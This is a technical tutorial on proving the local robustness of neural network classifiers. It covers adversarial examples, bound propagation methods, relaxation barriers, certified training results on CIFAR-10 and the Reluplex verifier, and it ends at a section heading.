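# Verifying the robustness of neural networks around single inputs and clusters of inputs

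## What a robustness check asks of a neural network

Robustness verification aims to prove mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer when its input changes within stated limits. The limits might let every pixel of a photograph become slightly lighter or darker, or let each sensor reading on an aircraft be slightly off. A successful proof covers every input within those limits, including those nobody has tried. Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores changed their answers after alterations that a person could hardly see. Interest has grown further as engineers have considered using networks in aircraft and cars.

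### Classifiers and two recurring test subjects

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a nonlinear function to the results. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on when its sum z is positive and off otherwise.

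Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. One is MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784, and each pixel is a number between 0 and 1. The labels are the ten digits.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It began as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers trained 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype. Each network has five inputs: the intruding aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs that score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The previous advisory and the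 time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so comparisons of scores are the reverse of those for a classifier that chooses the highest.

### How a small perturbation changes a label

A perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size or kind. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the perturbation that most increased a network's prediction error. They found that a barely perceptible one could change the label the network gave an image. The same perturbation could mislead a second network trained on different images. Researchers now call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

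Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. If each input to a neuron can change by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. The weighted sum then shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. With 784 pixels, weights of average absolute value 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is about 3.9, although each pixel changes by only a tenth of its range.

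Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network. It computes how the training error responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. At ε = 0.25, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of this type misclassify about 1% of ordinary test images. Random noise of the same size does far less harm, because its positive and negative contributions to each sum tend to cancel. A network can therefore pass thousands of random trials even when it misclassifies another input just as close to the original.

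Poor training data cannot be the whole cause of this weakness, since untrained networks have it too. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random weights. They proved that a single gradient step very probably reaches an adversarial example, typically at a distance on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of its dimension. For an input of MNIST's size, that square root is 28. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function. The second assumption excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

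### Distance, margin and local robustness

To prove anything about "small" perturbations, one must first choose how to measure them. Three distances are in common use, and a perturbation that is small under one can be large under another.

| Distance | Definition | All 784 pixels move by 0.1 | One pixel moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the sizes of all the changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 2.8 | 1 |
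| L-infinity | size of the largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

The epsilon-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x under the chosen measure. For L-infinity, the ball is a box in which each pixel can independently take any value from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. Most verifiers work with such boxes, partly because linear inequalities describe them exactly. Wurm (2024) notes in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that L1 and L-infinity are the only distances of this family whose balls have flat sides and can therefore be described this way.

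Let c be the correct label of x. The margin against a rival label j is the score of the correct label minus the score of the rival:

m_j(x') = f_c(x') − f_j(x').

The network assigns the correct label exactly when every margin is positive. Local robustness at x therefore means that m_j(x') > 0 for every x' in the epsilon-ball and every rival label j. For an MNIST image, this gives nine statements, one for each wrong digit. Sometimes only one of them matters, for instance, that the network never labels an altered 7 as a 1. Proving that statement over a region establishes targeted robustness.

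Many papers define local robustness slightly differently, requiring only that the network give every input in the ball the same label it gives x. The two definitions agree whenever the network labels x correctly. If it gives x and the rest of the ball the same wrong label, it satisfies the second definition but not the first. The usual summary figure, certified accuracy, is the same under either definition because it counts only test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

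Both definitions also rest on the assumption that a human observer would put every point of the region in the same class. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) states this explicitly. ε must be small enough for the assumption to hold. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, a uniformly grey image lies in the box around every digit, so no classifier could be locally robust at both a 3 and an 8, and a failed check at that radius would give no information about the network.

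### Attacks and proofs

An attack searches the ball for a counterexample, which is an input on which the property fails. If it finds one, the property does not hold on the ball. If it finds none, the ball may be safe or the search may have been too weak, and the history of the field is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them with attacks adapted to each.

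Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist attacks. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best of four models selected for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) falls from 79.7% to 62.3% at 4/255. A stronger attack could lower either model's accuracy under attack further. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robustness, since a better verifier can only raise it.

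A reported accuracy under attack already allows for some failures, so one more adversarial example does not refute it. But a certified claim covers every permitted perturbation of a specific input, so a single counterexample within the certified radius is enough to overturn it, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes.

A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Incomplete verifiers give up some precision for speed, so they return "unknown" for some robust balls, while complete verifiers can take a very long time to run.

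The names of the results can mislead a newcomer because verifiers usually receive the question in negated form, as whether some x' in the ball has a margin of zero or less. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that such an input exists and the property fails, while "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the property is proved. The field's annual competition also uses this convention (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the 2025 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce its counterexample, which the organisers could test by running the network.

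### One input, a cluster, or many inputs

A local robustness check determines whether one input is safe, but it covers only a small region around that input. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the L-infinity distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour and found that even the closest pair were 0.33 apart. A ball of radius 0.1 around one test image therefore contains no other test image, and a proof about that ball gives no guarantee for the next handwritten 7.

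For this reason, some methods check whether a whole region around a cluster of similar inputs with the same label is safe. Such a region can include points between and beyond the known examples, but this requires a stronger assumption that they all deserve that label. Other methods check many inputs together. In the version that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen study, each input keeps its own ball and its own verdict, and the gain comes from sharing work between similar computations. Another version considers a universal perturbation, which is a single change added to many inputs at once.

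A fourth question is about the whole system, such as whether an aircraft avoids a collision or a car stays in its lane. The answer depends on sensors, controllers and the physical world as well as on the network, so proofs about inputs alone cannot establish it.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues showed that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and such a method would also solve many other hard problems quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions q1, q2, q3 to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the single-ReLU expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 if a clause holds and 0 if it does not. The sum of these values can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution,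 so a tool that checked every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in this proof. One component, meant to force the inputs close to 0 or 1, also allowed other values. They repaired the argument, and the result still holds.

Their repair also shows why the problem is hard. If every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network becomes linear, because an "on" neuron passes its sum along unchanged and an "off" neuron outputs zero. Linear programming can search each such case efficiently, but there can be too many cases to search. A neuron that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region adds no cases, while an unstable neuron, one that can be either on or off within the region, can double the number. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300, the number in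 one ACAS Xu network, give up to about 2 × 10^90.

A wider ball tends to make more neurons unstable and the check slower. For one ACAS Xu input, proving local robustness took Katz and colleagues 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

Verification remains hard in the worst case even when the network's shape is restricted. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, establish it for deep networks only four neurons wide. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof of robustness has to rule out every counterexample, and there may be no short proof. Wurm therefore classifies local robustness for ReLU networks under L-infinity as co-NP-complete, the counterpart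 of NP-complete.

All of this describes the worst case, and actual networks are often easier to verify. In the ACAS Xu experiments, fixing about a tenth of the neurons often determined the rest.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the task concrete. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
m = h1 − h2 − 0.5

Here m is the margin, if we take the correct label's score to be h1 and its only rival's score to be h2 + 0.5. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the two sums are 1 and 0, so h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and m = 0.5, and the network answers correctly. But the second neuron is exactly at its switching point. Raising x1 by any amount turns it on, and raising x2 keeps it off, so it is unstable in every epsilon-ball around this input. A verifier has to decide, for a given ε, whether m stays positive over the whole square in which x1 and x2 each range from 0.5 − ε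 to 0.5 + ε.

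## Bounding the outputs of a network over a region

The square around (0.5, 0.5) contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot prove that the network is robust there. Bound propagation instead calculates lower and upper limits on the network's values, layer by layer, ending with a lower limit on the margin. If that limit is above zero, the margin is positive at every input in the region, and the network is locally robust there. The method is sound because the limits may be looser than the true range of values but never tighter. The looser they are, the less the method can prove.

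### Intervals

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest version, and it keeps one interval for each number in the network. Adding [a, b] to [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c], and a ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and constants b, it is convenient to track the centre μ and the half-width r of each interval:

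new centre = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W| r

Here |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Each layer needs two matrix products, so bounding a region takes about twice as much computation as running the network on one input. This method is usually called interval bound propagation (IBP).

At ε = 0.2, both inputs of the example network range over [0.3, 0.7]. The sum x1 + x2 then lies in [0.6, 1.4] and x1 − x2 lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. After the ReLUs, h1 lies in [0.6, 1.4] and h2 in [0, 0.4]. The margin m = h1 − h2 − 0.5 is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not prove that the margin stays positive.

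Yet the network is robust on this square. Where x1 is at least x2, both neurons are on and the margin is m = 2x2 − 0.5. Where x1 is smaller, the second neuron is off and m = x1 + x2 − 0.5. In both cases the margin is at least 0.1, which it reaches at (0.3, 0.3).

Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent, even though they have the same inputs. It pairs the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which can't occur together because the first requires x1 = 0.3 and the second requires x1 = 0.7. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a minimal example of this error. The expression x − x is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

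The same error arises when a verifier bounds each label's score separately and then compares the bounds. In an example from *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025), a robot uses a network to read a road sign, and the score for "stop" lies in [1, 3] while the score for "yield" lies in [2, 4]. The intervals overlap, so an incomplete verifier may have to return "unknown". But a network whose "yield" score is always exactly 1 higher than its "stop" score could produce the same intervals, and it would choose "yield" everywhere in the region. It is better to bound the margin directly, as a single expression, because shared terms can then cancel.

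### Zonotopes

Shared terms can cancel only if the method remembers where each piece of uncertainty came from. A zonotope does this by writing every value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. In the example,

x1 = 0.5 + 0.2e1

x2 = 0.5 + 0.2e2

so x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.2e1 + 0.2e2 and x1 − x2 = 0.2e1 − 0.2e2. Weighted sums lose nothing in this form, and x − x comes out as exactly zero.

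The loss occurs at unstable neurons, because the graph of a ReLU bends and no single linear expression can follow it. The method encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new noise term for the gap between them. For a sum z in [−0.4, 0.4], the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 0.2. The second neuron's output becomes h2 = 0.1 + 0.1e1 − 0.1e2 + 0.1e3, and the margin becomes

m = 0.4 + 0.1e1 + 0.3e2 − 0.1e3.

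Its smallest value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is better than −0.3 but still negative. Because the two lines have to be parallel, the zonotope also allows h2 to drop to −0.2, a value no ReLU can output. In a deeper network, impossible values like this would widen the bounds on every later layer. Zonotopes are still used, and the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues describes two entrants built around them, PyRAT and CORA.

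### Linear relaxation and substitution back to the input

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

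Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the method can choose one to suit the problem. Stable neurons need no bounding lines because they already act linearly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that being able to choose the slope gives CROWN and DeepPoly better results than earlier methods with parallel lines.

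To obtain a lower limit on the margin, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. It replaces each unstable neuron's output with one of that neuron's lines. An output with a positive weight takes the lower line, and an output with a negative weight takes the upper line.
3. Each line contains the neuron's sum z, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier inserts that sum and collects terms.
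4. It repeats this until only the inputs remain. The result has the form m ≥ c1x1 + … + cnxn + d, and over an L-infinity ball its smallest value is the value at the centre minus ε(|c1| + … + |cn|).

In the example, the first neuron stays on, so h1 = x1 + x2. The second has l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, and its upper line gives h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.2. Substituting both,

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.7.

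At the centre this equals 0.3, and moving within the box can lower it by at most 0.2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.4. The lower limit is therefore −0.1, the same as the zonotope's, because both methods use the same upper line and this calculation doesn't use the lower line.

Repeating the calculation with ε left as a symbol gives the radii that each method can certify.

| Method | Lower limit on m | At ε = 0.2 | Certifies every radius below |
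|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 − 4ε | −0.3 | 0.125 |
| Zonotope or linear relaxation | 0.5 − 3ε | −0.1 | about 0.167 |
| Exact minimum | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The linear limit falls 0.2 short of the true value because of the point (0.3, 0.3), where the second neuron's sum is zero. Its ReLU outputs zero there, but the upper line allows 0.2. In general, the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). Wide ranges [l, u] therefore produce large errors, which widen the ranges in the next layer.

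The method needs the bounds l and u for each neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. Interval arithmetic gives them exactly for the first layer. For later layers, the verifier can treat each neuron's sum as the output and run the full backward substitution on it. Salman and colleagues note that a practical network can require millions of these calculations, so the speed of each one matters.

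### Tuning the lower lines

DeepPoly and CROWN set each lower slope to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. For example, ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, so its minimum over [−0.4, 0.4] is 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with its lower bound gives −z/2 for slope 0 and z/2 for slope 1, and both have a minimum of −0.2 over this interval. A slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum of 0.

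Alpha-CROWN finds such slopes automatically by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. It computes how the final limit changes with each α, then adjusts all the α values together to raise the limit. This runs efficiently on graphics processors. Because every setting between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, the verifier can stop at any moment and keep the best limit so far. According to its developers in the competition report, α,β-CROWN also tunes the limits on intermediate layers together with the final one, which narrows the ranges [l, u].

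Tuning the slope of the lower line does not change the bound for the example network. The margin contains h2 only with a negative weight, so the calculation uses only the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

### What a failed proof means

At ε = 0.2, intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxation all fail to prove that the network is robust, although it is. A negative lower limit shows only that the margin can be negative in the relaxed network, which allows values the actual network cannot produce. It does not identify an input on which the actual network fails. For example, the linear limit is lowest at (0.3, 0.3), where the true margin is 0.1.

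Failures of this kind can affect almost every image, even with strong verifiers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports on a CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attacks, that withstands AutoAttack on 73.26% of test images at a perturbation radius of 2/255. A verifier combining relaxation with branch and bound, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500. Low certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network is fragile or only that it is hard to analyse.

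### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how much relaxations of this kind could improve. If we treat a ReLU as a function of its own sum z, the smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle, defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line. A linear program can impose all three constraints on every neuron at once, instead of using one lower line chosen in advance. This gives the tightest bound that any method relaxing each neuron in this way can reach. Salman and colleagues proved that a family of methods based on the dual form of the optimisation problem cannot produce a tighter one.

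They then computed this optimum for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. It was only slightly better than the bounds from an existing fast method. The smallest perturbation that a standard attack needed to change the label was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest perturbation the relaxation could rule out. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. The example network is exactly at the barrier, since the triangle relaxation also gives −0.1.

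Descriptions of the barrier often say that it limits every method that relaxes one neuron at a time, but that is too broad. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax neurons individually, but they describe a neuron's output in terms of all the inputs to its sum rather than the sum alone. This extra information is enough to solve the example. Since x2 is never below 0.3, x1 − x2 never exceeds x1 − 0.3. Since x1 − 0.3 is never negative, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds it either. Substituting this limit,

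m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − 0.3) − 0.5 = x2 − 0.2 ≥ 0.1,

which is the exact minimum. The triangle could not express this limit because it involves x1 on its own, and the triangle contains only the difference x1 − x2.

A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but the most useful one can be found in time proportional to the number of inputs. In the paper's experiments, a fast version of this method beat the best possible triangle method. The relaxation is not exact in general, because in deeper layers it treats the inputs to a neuron as independent intervals and loses the relationships between them.

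### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations keep some of those relationships by describing a group of neurons jointly. An early one, k-ReLU, considers up to k unstable neurons at a time. In the example, it would reduce to the triangle relaxation because only one neuron is unstable. Stronger versions also use the stable neurons in the layer.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) settled a long-open question by proving that such methods cannot give exact answers for every network, even with unlimited computing power. The paper considers an ideal method that finds the tightest convex description of each layer, and constructs a small network on which it fails. The network's two inputs each range from −1 to 1. After the first layer, the reachable values (u1, u2) include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the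 point halfway between them, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable values is 1. But a convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so the ideal method has to allow (1, 1), where the output is 0.

Scaling up the weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Describing several layers together does not help either, unless the description covers the whole network. If each description can cover only a fixed fraction of the layers, less than the whole, one can insert layers that copy their inputs unchanged until no single description spans both halves of the construction. The result also holds for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The paper calls this a universal convex barrier, and its proofs are formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

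The same work shows that multi-neuron relaxations still have an advantage over single-neuron ones. Earlier research had proved that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact limits for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers in [0, 1]. For example, the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a true maximum of 1, but the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. A modest multi-neuron relaxation gives exactly 1. Mao and colleagues proved that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network for which the ideal layer-by-layer method gives exact limits. Their construction uses the function's true minimum and maximum, which a verifier is trying to find, so it is not a practical way to build such networks. Splitting the region into suitable pieces also makes the limits exact. In the worst case, the ideal method needs no more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes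 exponentially fewer.

### Training networks so that the bounds succeed

Another approach is to leave the verifier alone and change the network. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong or unsure. The usual choice for classifiers depends only on the margins:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m_1) + e^(−m_2) + …),

with one term for each rival label. Certified training puts the lower limits from bound propagation in place of the margins themselves. Since smaller margins mean a larger loss, the result is never less than the worst loss anywhere in the ball. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which is never more than the true worst case.

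For the example at ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.47 at the centre and 0.64 at the worst point of the square, while the interval limit of −0.3 gives a loss of 0.85. Training on the interval loss pushes the network toward weights that give tighter interval bounds. Suppose training reduces the weight on h2 from 1 to 0.2. The interval limit becomes 0.6 − 0.08 − 0.5 = 0.02, so the proof now succeeds, but the true minimum is still 0.1. The network is easier to verify but no more robust, and it makes less use of the second neuron, which is one way certified training can reduce accuracy.

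Gowal and colleagues made the interval version practical in 2018 by starting with ordinary training, then gradually increasing ε and shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. Baader and colleagues report that Gowal et al.'s method achieved 32.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 49.49% accuracy on unaltered images.

Most later methods combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR runs an attack, then computes intervals over a smaller box around the input it finds. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss. The training loss in these methods may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier computes them on the finished network, regardless of how it was trained.

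The newest methods add a teacher network that has already been through adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to have internal values similar to the teacher's. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains the new network to match the teacher's output probabilities even on attacked images, and adds the usual interval loss. CC-Dist includes the interval bounds in the comparison with the teacher, while AD-CERT keeps them separate.

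### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Comparing these methods is hard because each has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and a paper usually reports only one setting. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore retuned four methods with the same automatic search and mapped the trade-off for each. One of the four, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the intermediate layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. The table gives percentages. Their comparison with earlier work lists two settings for each retuned method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

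| Method | Source | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
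| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, where each pixel can move by two of its 255 brightness steps, newer methods beat plain IBP by roughly nine percentage points of certified accuracy and ten or more of ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, there has been almost no progress among ReLU networks. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is half a point higher than that of a well-tuned version of the 2018 method, but De Palma's six repetitions of CC-Dist at this radius have a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.50 points, so a difference of that size could be noise.

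SortNet, the best method at 8/255, is not a ReLU network. Its design guarantees that changing each input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. A margin above 2ε at the centre therefore proves robustness without any relaxation. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. At 2/255, however, SortNet is well behind the best method.

AD-CERT networks lose more ordinary accuracy relative to their teachers at the larger radius. Both have the same architecture, so the comparison is direct. At 2/255 the teacher labels 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and the certified network 79.21%. At 8/255 the figures are 73.55% and 53.69%. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 falls much less, from 41.99% for the teacher to 36.69% for the certified network. This network's certified accuracy is 35.84%, so nearly every image on which it resists the attack is also proven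 robust. For networks trained this way, better verifiers could add less than one percentage point to certified accuracy at this radius, and any further improvement has to come from the networks themselves.

Published figures of this kind are also somewhat too high as predictions for new images. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose their settings using results on the test images, and they did the same in their main comparison to keep the numbers comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method. Individual certificates are still valid, but a smaller share of new images would receive one than the published figures suggest.

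Small differences between results from different laboratories also call for caution because the same method can score differently in different setups. De Palma's method certified 64.60% of images at 2/255 in its original setup, but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues ran it with a different teacher in their own setup. That gap is much larger than most of the gaps between recent methods.

### Looser bounds can train better networks

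Networks trained with interval bounds, the loosest kind, have repeatedly reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained with linear relaxations. This is surprising because tighter bounds should give a more accurate training loss and therefore a better network. De Palma relates the result to how smoothly the bounds change during training, as do Melis and colleagues. Interval bounds vary continuously with the weights. Bounds from tighter methods can change abruptly, as when CROWN switches a lower slope from 0 to 1 because u has just grown larger than −l. The loss then jumps, which disrupts gradient-based training. Melis and colleagues also cite evidence that interval training changes the network so that its interval bounds become tight, an effect that other relaxations do not have.

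The finding does not always hold. In the retuned comparison, CROWN-IBP certified about five points more than plain IBP at 2/255 and about one point less at 8/255. In the automatic search, CROWN-IBP did best at the smaller radius when it used the tighter bounds until the end of training, and at the larger radius when it switched almost entirely to intervals. Loose bounds also have no advantage after training. All the recent methods in the table train with intervals and then verify with tight linear bounds and branch and bound.

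### What interval-friendly networks can compute

Despite the accuracy gap, networks simple enough for interval arithmetic can represent complicated classifiers, as Baader and colleagues proved. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval limits, on every box in the set, differ from the true minimum and maximum of f by at most δ. A box may be a single point, so the network also approximates f itself.

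The theorem is consistent with the result about the larger of two numbers. That result rules out exact bounds, while the theorem allows an error of δ, which can be arbitrarily small but must be greater than zero.

The theorem implies that how easy a network is to certify depends on the particular network and not on the function it computes. Baader and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that both compute 1 − x on [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the range [0, 1.5] for one and the correct range [0, 1] for the other. The theorem also implies that, in principle, every accurate and robust classifier has a close approximation that interval arithmetic can certify.

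The theorem gives no useful bound on the size of that copy and no method for training it. The proof divides the range of f into thin slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid over the input space. For an MNIST image, a grid with only three points per pixel has 3^784 points, or about 10^374. Much smaller copies may exist. The low certified accuracy at 8/255 could therefore reflect networks that are too small, training methods that are too weak, or both.

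## Splitting into cases until the answer is exact

Intervals, zonotopes and ordinary linear relaxation could not determine whether the example network was robust at ε = 0.2. A complete verifier can prove that it is by treating the two states of the second neuron separately. The margin is 2x2 − 0.5 when the neuron is on and x1 + x2 − 0.5 when it is off, and both are at least 0.1 on the square. At a radius of 0.25, the margin is exactly zero at the corner (0.25, 0.25), so that corner is a counterexample.

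Since each further unstable neuron can double the number of cases, complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid visiting most of them.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, postpones splitting into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts from trial values, picks a variable outside its limits, moves it back inside, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It repeats this until every variable is within its limits or no further adjustment is possible.

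Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its sum and one for its output, and at first allows the output to differ from max(0, sum). It repairs variables that are outside their limits, then neurons whose output doesn't equal max(0, sum). It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing that neuron five times.

A small example from the paper shows why this can work without any splitting. The network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons, whose sums are x and −x. Its output is the two neurons' outputs added together. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

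1. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. To keep the output equation true, it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's sum is still 0, which does not match its output, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. The sum has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 answers the query.

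During the search, Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable. If the limits force a neuron's sum to be positive, the neuron is on and needs no split. If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the current combination of cases is impossible. The cause may lie several splits back. For example, if a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

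Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the four logic solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within about a second each and ran out of time on the other five, which all required case splitting. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

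Harder properties took far longer. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 2.7 hours each on average and 1.5 million splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations.

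### One binary variable per unstable neuron

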